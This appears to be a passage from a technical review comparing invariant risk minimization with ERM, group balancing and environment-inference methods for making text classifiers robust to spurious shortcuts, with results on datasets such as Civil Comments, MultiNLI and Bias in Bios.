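Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether the origin of a shortcut matters. They used DistilBERT as a *frozen* encoder, keeping its weights fixed, and trained only a linear classifier on the 768 numbers the encoder produces for each text. ERM and IRM therefore trained the same small set of weights on the same features.

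The three tasks were to predict whether an Amazon book review was helpful, which of four topics an AG News article belonged to, and whether a film description was of a thriller or a romance. Each task had three versions:

- For shortcuts produced by the label, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels and then inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
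- For confounding, a hidden variable changed some of the labels, and the inserted word revealed that variable with 99% or 90% reliability.
- For selection, they inserted nothing and chose examples in which an existing property matched the label 70% or 90% of the time. The property was the star rating for book reviews and the length of the text for the other two tasks.

The OOD test reversed each of these relationships. The table gives OOD accuracy for ERM followed by IRM.

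| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points, but lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data that resembled the training set. The researchers also varied the gap between environments, which Choe and colleagues had done only for images. With no gap, IRM behaved like ERM. A small gap often produced a clear improvement, and wider gaps tended to help more.

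The choice of λ weakens these results. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 because it gave the best or nearly the best OOD accuracy in 31 of 48 conditions, so they used the kind of data that the model is meant to handle without having seen. They report 48 conditions, but the design they list, with three datasets, three sources, four noise levels and two strengths, would give 72.

The results of that search also conflict with the main results for confounding. In all 12 confounding conditions in the appendix, ERM has higher OOD accuracy than IRM at every λ tried. On news topics without label noise, for example, ERM scores 87.5% and IRM with λ = 100 scores 82.9%, but in the main results ERM scores 24.4% and IRM 69.9%. The appendix text still states that every version of IRM consistently beat ERM. The search may have used different test conditions for confounding, but the paper does not explain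 the discrepancy. Its evidence is therefore stronger for shortcuts that come from the label or from selection.

### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested shortcuts that have meaning of their own, such as gender. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled by profession and gender, and trained a classifier to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. The classifier did not receive gender as a separate input, but names and pronouns usually reveal it. The researchers resampled the biographies so that gender matched the typical gender of the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. In the test data, gender never matched, so every nurse was a man and every physician was a woman.

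Average OOD accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM, and IRM did better on every pair. The gain averaged 43.9 points for the five pairs that DistilBERT represents most similarly and 26.9 for the five it represents least similarly. This makes sense if a classifier relies more on gender when the professions are harder to tell apart. But IRM also gained 44.6 points on DJs and nurses, a dissimilar pair. Its accuracy on attorneys and paralegals was only 47.1%, even after a gain of 38.8 points.

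The correlation between gender and profession occurs naturally, but the researchers set its strengths artificially in this experiment. They also flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender more useful for prediction relative to words about the profession. In a six-profession version, which they ran only once, ERM still reached 70.6% on reversed data, and only 25.6% of its predictions followed gender.

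ActorCorr tests a much rarer shortcut, using a method adapted from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025), a study of how language models process shortcuts internally. In 5% of the film reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, mostly in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The table shows accuracy when the researchers left test reviews unchanged, added a name that agreed with the label, or added one that contradicted it.

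| Model | All versions | Unchanged | Name agrees | Name contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

IRM with λ = 100 was much less sensitive to the names but less accurate overall. With λ = 10, overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above ERM's, but a contradicting name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for ERM. No single λ gave both the highest accuracy and the lowest sensitivity. Overall accuracy also favours ERM because it includes reviews in which the name indicates the correct label.

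For λ = 100, adding Morgan Freeman's name to negative reviews lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while adding Adam Sandler's to positive ones raised it by 5.1. Because these effects partly cancel, the average drop caused by a contradicting name was only 4.9 points, although the average size of the change was about 10. The model had therefore not learned to ignore the names. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT may already associate the two actors with different things, which would make the same penalty affect the two names unequally.

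Raising prevalence from 5% to 10% and then 25% increased the largest gain in overall accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9 and then 1.1 points. Dranker and colleagues' results would suggest such an increase, but the differences are too small to be conclusive. The best λ was 10 at the two lower prevalences and between 25 and 50 at the highest.

### Why the gains differ so much

Much of the difference between the studies depends on whether the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the true signal does. The table compares three tests in which it is known, at least approximately, how well each predicts those labels.

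| Test | Shortcut alone | True signal alone | ERM, OOD | IRM, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy letters | 85% | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Punctuation in reviews | 85% | about 62% | 30.4% | 61.4% |
| Markers in SNLI | 80% | about 90% | 79.2% | 83.5% |

IRM gained a great deal when the shortcut was the better guide and little when the sentences were. Label noise can move a task from one situation to the other. Suppose that the text gives the correct label 95% of the time, and that experimenters flip a share η of the training labels before planting a shortcut that matches the result 80% of the time. The text then agrees with a share

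0.95(1 − η) + 0.05η

of the training labels. This falls below 80% once η exceeds about 17%. If the text and the shortcut each give a yes-or-no signal and make their errors independently, ERM follows the more reliable one whenever they disagree. On a test where the shortcut is always wrong and the labels are clean, its accuracy would drop from 95% to zero at that point. A predictor based on the text alone would stay at 95%.

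Real classifiers weigh many cues, so the change is more gradual, as Grunenwald and colleagues' search results show. The next table gives the difference in OOD accuracy, in percentage points, between IRM with λ = 100 and ERM.

| Task and source of the shortcut | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, label | −7.4 | +13.7 | +39.2 | +49.6 |
| Book reviews, label | +26.4 | +42.3 | +56.0 | +61.1 |
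| Film genres, label | +16.9 | +36.6 | +58.4 | +66.3 |
| News topics, selection | +7.7 | +26.1 | +37.5 | +41.3 |
| Book reviews, selection | +15.6 | +22.8 | +40.3 | +40.0 |
| Film genres, selection | +16.5 | +32.0 | +47.7 | +55.9 |

IRM's advantage over ERM grows with noise mostly because ERM gets worse. For shortcuts produced by the label in book reviews, ERM fell from 41.2% to 6.1% as noise increased, while IRM stayed at about 67%. Even without added noise, IRM beat ERM by 26.4 points on that task, probably because the text of a review is a weak guide to whether readers will find it helpful. The text of a news article is a much better guide to its topic, and ERM did better than IRM on news articles when no noise was added.

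Label noise may also explain some of the variation in the main results. For selection, ERM's main result on film genres was 20.9%, close to its 20.0% in the search with 20% noise and far from its 54.2% without noise. Its corresponding results on book reviews and news topics were close to its results without noise. The larger gain on film genres may therefore be due more to noisier labels than to the film descriptions themselves.

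Choe and colleagues found a similar pattern with coloured digits. Without label noise, ERM reached 92.7% on the reversed test and IRMv1 reached 91.0%, despite training for twenty times as many steps. A greyscale network reached 97.9%, so colour still reduced ERM's accuracy somewhat, but IRMv1 did not recover the loss. When they kept the label noise and weakened colour until shape predicted the label better, IRMv1 still scored higher than ERM, 71.6% to 61.6%. A shortcut can therefore do harm even when it is no stronger than the true signal, though removing it then helps less.

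The planted words matched the labels after the flips, so the noise weakened the text but not the shortcut. For Bias in Bios, the description of the data suggests that the researchers flipped labels after matching gender to profession. If so, the noise also reduced the match between gender and the training labels, from 99% to 74.5% in one environment and from 80% to 65% in the other. Since the noise then weakened both signals, it is less clear that it made a model more likely to rely on gender.

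The encoder probably matters too. A linear classifier on 768 fixed features cannot memorise 80,000 examples with noisy labels, so its loss stays well above zero and the penalty can still measure differences between environments. Fine-tuning BERT changes over a hundred million weights, so the model can fit its training examples closely, which shrinks the penalty. Zhou, Lin and colleagues find in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* that very large networks are easier to train, but that greater size does not improve generalisation under IRM as it can under ERM. A frozen encoder may also make the true signal harder to use, which would push ERM towards the shortcut and leave more room to improve on ERM.

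Choe and colleagues used fixed word vectors and found a large gain, while Dranker and colleagues and Huang and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models and found small ones. But the fine-tuned models were tested on data with stronger true signals, and in several tests the shortcuts were real. A large gain does not require a frozen encoder, because IRM's largest gain came on the toy letters, where a small network learned all its weights. None of these studies compares a frozen and a fine-tuned encoder on the same data with the same shortcut, so how much freezing the encoder matters remains unknown.

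The results also differ because the researchers chose settings differently. Choe and colleagues and Grunenwald and colleagues used OOD accuracy to choose λ. Dranker and colleagues fixed λ at 10,000 after one epoch of nearly ordinary training and used data like the training set to decide when to stop training. Changing λ can greatly affect accuracy. On news topics with selection and 20% label noise, OOD accuracy was 80.6% with λ = 75 and 61.2% with λ = 125.

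## Toxic comments and other text with naturally occurring groups

Toxicity detection, the task of flagging abusive comments, has shortcuts that arise naturally, unlike the controlled tests, in which researchers chose each shortcut and set its strength. Much online abuse targets particular groups of people, so mentions of those groups correlate with toxicity. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments on news articles. Annotators labelled about 28% of the comments about Black people as toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments. A classifier that relies on mentions of a group instead of signs of abuse will tend to flag harmless comments such as "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?"

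The correlation probably varies between sources. A mention of a minority is likely to be a much stronger sign of abuse on a white supremacist forum than on one that welcomes diversity. Adragna and colleagues therefore suggest that separate forums could serve as environments for IRM.

### Reversing the correlation between identity and toxicity

For their own experiment, they sampled environments from Civil Comments. In each environment, half the comments were toxic and half mentioned a chosen identity. The presence or absence of the mention matched the toxicity label for 80% of comments in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment, as in Colored MNIST. They added no label noise because toxicity labels are already noisy.

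A pretrained encoder turned each comment into a fixed list of numbers, and Adragna and colleagues trained a logistic regression on these numbers with ERM or IRMv1. They measured fairness mainly by *equalised odds*, which requires a classifier to have the same false positive and false negative rates whether or not a comment mentions the identity. The distance in the table is the average difference in these rates between the two groups of comments, in percentage points. Each cell gives ERM first and IRM second. "Neurodiverse" covers comments about mental illness and about intellectual or learning disabilities.

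| Identity | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy on the reversed test | Equalised odds distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% / 80.6% | 48.2% / 58.1% | 49.6 / 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7% / 81.1% | 48.6% / 57.0% | 48.8 / 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% / 78.7% | 55.7% / 60.5% | 38.2 / 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% / 80.3% | 63.0% / 62.5% | 26.9 / 25.0 |

IRM gained between 5 and 10 points on the reversed test for three identities and nothing for the fourth. Even the best of these results is well below the 80.3% reached by a logistic regression trained and tested on comments that mention no identity, which the researchers treat as a rough ceiling.

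The accuracies also show how much each model relied on the mention. If a model's accuracy is a when the mention matches the label and m when it does not, its overall accuracy is 0.85a + 0.15m on data like the training set and 0.1a + 0.9m on the reversed test. For the Black identity, solving these equations gives a = 93% and m = 43% for ERM, and a = 85% and m = 55% for IRM. The gaps between a and m, about 50 points for ERM and 30 for IRM, are the equalised odds distances in the table, so IRM reduced the reliance on the mention by about two fifths.

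Adragna and colleagues also report *demographic parity*, which requires a classifier to flag the same share of comments with and without the mention. IRM's distance from parity was 2.4 points for the Black identity, and ERM's was 10.3. But the measure is a poor guide on this test because a perfect classifier would have a distance of 80 points, since 10% of the comments with the mention are toxic, compared with 90% of those without it.

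To test whether IRM's advantage came from ignoring the identity, the researchers added an explicit indicator of it to the input. Accuracy on the reversed test fell by 8 to 16 points for ERM and 2 to 6 points for IRM, so IRM did rely less on the identity when it was explicitly marked.

They then concluded that the stable feature IRM had found was probably the length of the comment. They replaced the encoder with vectors for individual words, which they either summed or averaged over each comment. Only the sum grows with the length of the comment. With sums, ERM scored 56.5% on the reversed test and IRM 62.3%. With averages, ERM scored 12.0%, close to the 10% from a rule that uses only the identity, and IRM scored 50%, no better than guessing.

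Averaging also makes the text features much smaller relative to the identity indicator. A regularised model tends to neglect features that need large weights, so this could explain part of the collapse. If length was the stable feature, IRM found a relationship that held in all the training environments but has little to do with abuse. That relationship would probably fail on a platform that limits post length.

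Adragna and colleagues used labelled test data to choose settings, as was done for Colored MNIST. For each method, they kept the combination, out of 50, that had the highest combined accuracy on the training-like data and the reversed test set.

### CivilComments with its natural proportions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. Its version of Civil Comments, usually written CivilComments, leaves the correlation between identity and toxicity at its natural strength. It has 269,038 training comments and 133,782 test comments, and the two sets come from different articles. At least ten crowd workers reviewed each comment for toxicity.

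The benchmark covers eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. For each identity, toxic and non-toxic comments form separate groups, which gives 16 overlapping groups, and the main score is the lowest accuracy on any group. Splitting by label can reveal when a classifier has the same overall accuracy for two identities but wrongly flags non-toxic comments about one and misses toxic comments about the other.

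Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT with several methods. "Balanced sampling" in the table means ordinary training on equal numbers of examples from each listed group.

| Method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Balanced sampling | Toxic or not | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | Toxic or not | 90.2% | 69.1% |
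| Balanced sampling | Toxic or not, Black or not | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| CORAL | Toxic or not, Black or not | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| IRM | Toxic or not, Black or not | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO | Toxic or not, Black or not | 89.9% | 70.0% |

IRM's worst-group accuracy is 10.3 points higher than ERM's, but the invariance penalty accounts for only 0.1 points of that gain, far less than the variation between runs. This implementation of IRM also samples equally from its four groups, and balanced sampling without any penalty scores 66.2%. For both IRM and CORAL, the best penalty weight found in the search was the smallest value tried.

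The four groups could hardly have worked as environments for IRM, because every comment in a group has the same label. The best classifier for a toxic group labels every comment toxic, while the best for a non-toxic group labels none toxic, so no useful predictor can be optimal in both. CORAL's penalty would make the features of toxic and non-toxic comments alike, which removes the difference the classifier needs. The experiment shows that IRM's gain came from balanced sampling, but it does not show how IRM would perform with forums or news sites as environments.

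Balancing only the two labels, without using identity information, raised worst-group accuracy by 13.2 points. ERM mainly failed by missing toxic comments of all kinds, including 42.6% of those that mention other religions. If 11% of comments are toxic, a classifier that flags nothing is right 89% of the time, so ERM flags a comment only on strong evidence. Balancing the labels adds log(0.89/0.11), or about 2.1, to the log-odds of toxicity, which raises an 11% predicted chance of toxicity to 50%. Lowering ERM's decision threshold from 50% to 11% should have a similar effect. This fits the calibration results of Wald and colleagues on the same dataset, where most of the improvement came from an adjustment that ignored the groups.

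Differences between identities remained after balancing. Group DRO with the two labels as groups correctly classified 92.6% of the harmless comments that mention Christians, but only 76.0% of those that mention LGBTQ people, 73.4% for White people and 72.2% for Black people. Koh and colleagues therefore defined the training groups by whether a comment mentions Black people as well as by label. Accuracy on comments about Black people rose slightly but fell for some other groups, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people.

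### Amazon reviews from new reviewers

The other WILDS dataset of ordinary prose contains Amazon product reviews, and the task is to predict the star rating, from one to five. Each reviewer is an environment. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 75 reviews by each of 1,334 other people. To check that a model works for nearly everyone, Koh and colleagues report the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

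| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| CORAL | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| IRM | 70.5% | 52.4% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| Balanced sampling of ratings | 68.6% | 52.0% |

ERM's accuracy ranged from 12% for one reviewer to 100% for another. If ERM were equally accurate for every reviewer, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, so its accuracy does differ between reviewers. No method reduced this difference. One review out of 75 is 1.3 percentage points, so the gaps between methods in the last column amount to about one review. IRM's lower average accuracy is more reliable evidence because it is based on about 100,000 reviews.

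The reviewers being new explains only a small part of the problem, since ERM still scored only 57.3% at the 10th percentile on new reviews by people in the training set. A more likely cause is that people use the stars differently. One reviewer in the dataset complains that the colour of some shoes fades very quickly but gives them five stars. If one person gives five stars for "works well" and another gives four, the relation between text and label itself changes, and no choice of words can make it invariant. An invariant predictor would have to discard such phrases, although they are useful on average.

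WILDS also includes a code completion task, in which a model predicts the next token in Python programs from new repositories. ERM scored 67.9% on the names of classes and methods, and IRM scored 64.3%. CivilComments was the only dataset in the benchmark where IRM beat ERM.

The choice of datasets behind these results favours methods other than ERM, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets where the shift clearly hurt ERM's performance. They left out Amazon reviews split by product category or by time, and Yelp reviews split by user or by time, because ERM lost little accuracy on them. Many natural shifts in text may therefore reduce accuracy too little for an invariance method to help.

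### Choosing settings without test data

Most of IRM's successes on text depended on choosing λ with data from the test distribution. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examines what happens without such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped create IRM, argue that a method for new environments is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

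Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. They compared nine methods, including ERM, IRM, Group DRO and CORAL. For each method and each choice of test environment, they drew 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They then chose among the 20 in three ways:

- by accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments;
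- by leaving out each training environment in turn and averaging the accuracies on the ones left out;
- by accuracy on examples from the test environment, which they call an oracle because a real user would not have them.

| Data used to choose settings | Seven datasets, ERM / IRM | Colored MNIST, ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% / 66.0% | 52.0% / 51.8% |
| Training environments left out in turn | 63.8% / 62.9% | 34.2% / 36.3% |
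| Test environment | 68.9% / 69.2% | 58.5% / 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. On Colored MNIST, averaged over three choices of test environment, IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points with the oracle but had no advantage when its settings were chosen using the training environments.

When the test environment is the one with reversed colours, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. The same is true of held-out examples from the training environments, so a model that uses colour scores higher on them. Choosing λ by this score therefore selects a value too small to stop the model from using colour. Validating on a left-out training environment does not help either, because colour still matches the label 80% or 90% of the time there.

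Two features of DomainBed limit what it implies for text. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compared sample sizes and found that IRM has no clear advantage over ERM in that situation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also trained ERM with a larger network than earlier studies had used and randomly changed the colours and cropping of most images. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM then reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best published method. They point out that such techniques might also improve other methods.

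On Amazon reviews, IRM did slightly worse than ERM even though Koh and colleagues chose λ using reviews from people who were in neither the training set nor the test set. This is a fair imitation of the real task, so better data for choosing settings would not have been enough to make IRM beat ERM.

### Balancing groups, upweighting errors and retraining the last layer

If group labels are available, there are simpler ways to use them than an invariance penalty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. Besides IRM and Group DRO, they tested three cheaper remedies:

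- *Balancing* gives every group the same influence, either by sampling from all groups equally often or by giving larger weights to examples from small groups.
- *Just train twice* (JTT) first trains an ordinary model to find the examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model with larger weights on those examples.
- *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) keeps the features of an ordinary model and retrains only its last layer, on held-out data with equal numbers from each group.

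The table gives results with BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI, with the same six MultiNLI groups as Sagawa and colleagues. Each cell shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.4% / 63.7% | 80.9% / 66.8% |
| IRM | 85.5% / 63.2% | 77.8% / 63.6% |
| Group DRO | 81.8% / 70.6% | 81.1% / 76.0% |
| Equal sampling | 82.2% / 73.3% | 77.2% / 72.3% |
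| Equal weights | 82.5% / 72.5% | 81.0% / 68.8% |
| JTT | 83.3% / 64.3% | 80.9% / 69.1% |
| DFR | 83.3% / 69.6% | 81.7% / 68.5% |

Yang and colleagues chose the settings for these results by worst-group accuracy on the test set. Even with this advantage, IRM did no better than ERM, while equal sampling gained 9.6 points on CivilComments and 5.5 on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues had found no benefit from equal sampling on MultiNLI, so its effect seems to depend on the training settings. JTT hardly helped on CivilComments, possibly because an ordinary model's mistakes include many comments with doubtful labels, and giving those comments more weight would make the second model learn more noise.

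Most of these gains require group labels. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with no group labels in the training or validation data. IRM can't be used in this setting, and the other methods balance classes instead of groups. On MultiNLI, the best method then beat ERM by only 0.4 points. MultiNLI's three classes are already about equally common, so balancing them changes little. On CivilComments, a mild reweighting of the two classes reached 68.6%, compared with 63.2% for ERM, while JTT fell to 51.0%.

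The rule for deciding when to stop training mattered as much as the method. On CivilComments, stopping at the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 13.7 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worse of the two classes reduced the gap to 3.2 points, and it needs no group labels. This second rule works when the main problem is a rare class, but it would not filter out a shortcut that works equally well for both classes.

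DFR assumes that ordinary training learns useful features and that only the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Yang and colleagues tested this by rebalancing the training of the features and of the last layer separately. Rebalancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 11.9 points on datasets where the main problem was a rare class and by 8.1 points where it was a spurious correlation. Where the main problem was a rare attribute, rebalancing the last layer gave no improvement, and rebalancing the training of the features gave 1.1 points.

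They put MultiNLI in the last category, although earlier work treats negation as a standard example of a spurious correlation. They measure spurious correlation by the mutual information between the attribute and the label, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which is low for any rare cue. If two labels are equally common, a cue that is present in every example and matches the label in 90% of them scores 0.53. A word that appears in only 5% of examples, and goes with one label in 90% of those, scores 0.04. A model can still rely heavily on such a word wherever it occurs.

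Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, retrain the last layer without group labels, using equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss held-out examples from each class. A model that uses a shortcut tends to have a high loss where the shortcut is misleading and a low loss where it works, so the selected examples contain a more even mixture of both kinds. On two image datasets, examples that contradicted the shortcut were more common among those with the highest losses.

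Avoiding group labels has another advantage when a dataset contains several shortcuts. Ghaznavi and colleagues built an image dataset with two shortcuts and labelled only one. Their own method reduced reliance on both shortcuts more than methods that used the labels did. The same problem could arise with comments if a researcher balances the data for only one identity.

The language model also affects the result. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CivilComments, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 66.2% with BERT, 63.1% with RoBERTa, 59.6% with DistilBERT and 14.7% with GPT-2. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups (DFR) raised the first three to between 67% and 70%, and GPT-2 to 51.9%. Replacing DistilBERT with BERT raised worst-group accuracy by 6.6 points under ERM but only 2.1 under DFR. All these models date from 2018 or 2019 and are far smaller than current language models, whose features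 may already better distinguish abuse from the mention of an identity.

### Limits of worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a noisy measure because it depends on the smallest groups. The CivilComments test set in WILDS has only 520 toxic comments that mention other religions. An accuracy of 57% on them has a sampling error of about two points, not counting variation between training runs. The worst group can also change from run to run, and taking the minimum of 16 noisy estimates biases the score downward.

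A low score does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Annotators may disagree more often about comments on certain identities, which would lower any classifier's accuracy on those groups. Koh and colleagues could not measure this directly because the groups are too small to train a good model on each one. Comments about Black people, for instance, make up less than 4% of the training data.

Improving the worst group can also make other errors more common. Across many models, Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy went with lower *precision*, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. On CivilComments, equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 73.3%, but precision fell from 57.8% to 50.2% in the class where it was lowest, presumably the toxic one. If so, about half of the comments that the balanced model flagged were harmless. That may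 be acceptable if a human moderator reviews each flagged comment, but it is a serious problem if the site deletes them automatically.

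## Where environments come from when none are given

Every invariance penalty needs training data already divided into environments, but most text corpora contain only texts and labels. The division can come from metadata, from new versions of the texts, or from an algorithm that infers it. It is useful only if the shortcut's ability to predict the label varies across environments while the true signal's stays the same.

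### Metadata

The easiest source is metadata, such as a text's date, outlet, author or annotator. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) divides AI papers published between 2009 and 2020 into four periods, and also uses a news collection that records each article's publisher.

Splitting by outlet assumes that outlets differ in style and subject matter but that the same wording implies the same label everywhere. It also helps only with shortcuts that differ between outlets. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) treats the recorded source of each text in one corpus as its genre, but finds no metadata that gives its topic. Environments based on source would differ in genre, but a shortcut based on topic might be equally reliable in all of them.

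Authors and annotators are riskier choices because they can affect the label directly. Amazon reviewers differ in how they use the star scale. In natural language inference, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, so a split by worker could reveal that some use negation more than others. In toxicity detection, however, annotators judge comments that already exist. If one annotator calls mild insults toxic and another does not, a split by annotator makes those insults look like an unstable signal.

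Lopez-Paz advises against using time slices as environments for models that keep learning after deployment, because the models would discard new patterns as unstable. He also cites the philosopher Federica Russo, who argues that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

### Pairs of original and edited texts

People can also create the variation themselves, by editing a text just enough to change its label. *PairCFR* (2024) uses two collections made this way. One has 2,440 film reviews, each with a revised version that expresses the opposite sentiment. The other has 2,266 SNLI examples, each with four edited versions.

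The original reviews and their edited versions can serve as two environments. Suppose that 70% of the original reviews containing "horror" are negative. If every edit reverses the sentiment but keeps that word, only 30% of the edited reviews containing it are negative, so its link to sentiment looks unstable. This comparison assumes that the editor changes everything that bears on the label. If a review calls a film "gripping" and "superb", and the editor replaces only "superb", then "gripping" will look as unstable as "horror".

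In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020), a sentiment classifier trained only on original reviews scored 55.3% on edited ones, little better than guessing. Adding edited reviews to the training data raised that score to 88.7%. An extra loss term that uses the relation between each text and its edit raised it to 91.2%, and accuracy on original reviews rose from 82.0% to 83.8%. The gain on edited reviews is weaker evidence about other kinds of new text, because the training and test edits came from the same procedure.

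Another kind of edit keeps the label and changes something irrelevant to it. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) gives the example of rewriting a helpful review in a negative tone and still labelling it helpful. The editor must already know that tone is irrelevant.

Manual editing is accurate but expensive, so *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) uses language models and auxiliary data to write alternative versions of clinical notes. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal edits produce only simplistic changes. Their looser, generated rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than manual edits did in some settings.

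### Environment inference

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, infer the environments from the training data. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM on all the data.
2. Keep this model fixed and search for the division of the examples on which it most violates invariance.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM, Group DRO or a similar method.

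The second step runs IRM in reverse. IRM adjusts the model to reduce the penalty for given environments, while EIIL adjusts the environments to increase the penalty for a given model. Each example i has a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e, and the search maximises

‖∇_w R̃ᵉ(w·Φ)‖, where R̃ᵉ(Φ) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) ℓ(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

In the worked example for IRMv1, the shortcut matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Suppose we lose the environment labels and the reference model uses only the shortcut, with a confidence of 85%. The worst split for this model puts all the examples where the shortcut matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The gradients are −0.26 and +1.47 respectively, compared with ±0.087 in the original environments. If the two features make their errors independently, the true feature still matches the label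 75% of the time in both new environments, so an invariant learner can keep it. The inferred environments therefore expose the shortcut better than the original ones. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 68.4% test accuracy with inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones.

EIIL depends on the reference model having learned the shortcut. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise in Colored MNIST below 10%, ERM learned shape instead of colour. EIIL then split the data by whether shape matched the label, which made shape look unstable, and the final model failed.

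For CivilComments, they replaced the slow gradient search with a faster rule that groups examples by the reference model's confidence and separates the two labels within each group. In this case, the rule put the comments that the reference model had classified correctly in one environment and those it had misclassified in the other. They then trained with Group DRO.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
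|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.0% | 61.6% |
| EIIL with Group DRO | 90.5% | 67.0% |
| Group DRO with true group labels | 89.0% | 69.8% |

EIIL closed about two thirds of the gap without using group labels in training, though Creager and colleagues did use them to choose the settings. The experiment did not use an invariance penalty. Identity groups may also have contributed little to the gain, since Koh and colleagues got better results with the same language model just by balancing the two classes.

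Ghaznavi and colleagues used held-out data to measure how well EIIL separates the groups. On datasets with strong spurious correlations, a minority group's share differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two inferred environments. The difference was only 0.8 points for the minority class in CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the classes in MultiNLI. They list worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI as 61.2% for EIIL with Group DRO and 64.8% for ERM.

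### Twin models that flag each other's mistakes

Methods that infer environments from errors need a reference model that has learned the shortcut but has not memorised the exceptions. This usually means stopping its training at exactly the right moment, and finding that moment requires validation data with group labels. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training two models, each on a random half of the data. Each example can then be judged by the model that was not trained on it and so cannot have memorised it.

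During training, XRM also changes some of the labels. If the twin that has not seen an example gives its favoured label a probability of p, XRM replaces the current label with that one with probability

(p − 1/n) · n/(n − 1),

where n is the number of classes. With two classes this is 2p − 1, so a prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time, and a 50% guess never does. Confident mistakes on new examples often come from a shortcut. Copying them into the labels makes the other twin rely on the shortcut more, and its own mistakes then do the same in return.

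After training, XRM puts every example that either twin misclassifies into one environment and the rest into the other. It chooses settings without group labels, by keeping the pair of twins with the most changed labels at the end of training. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Group DRO with three kinds of groups.

| Dataset | Class labels only | XRM environments and class labels | Human group labels |
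|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 72.1% | 73.4% |

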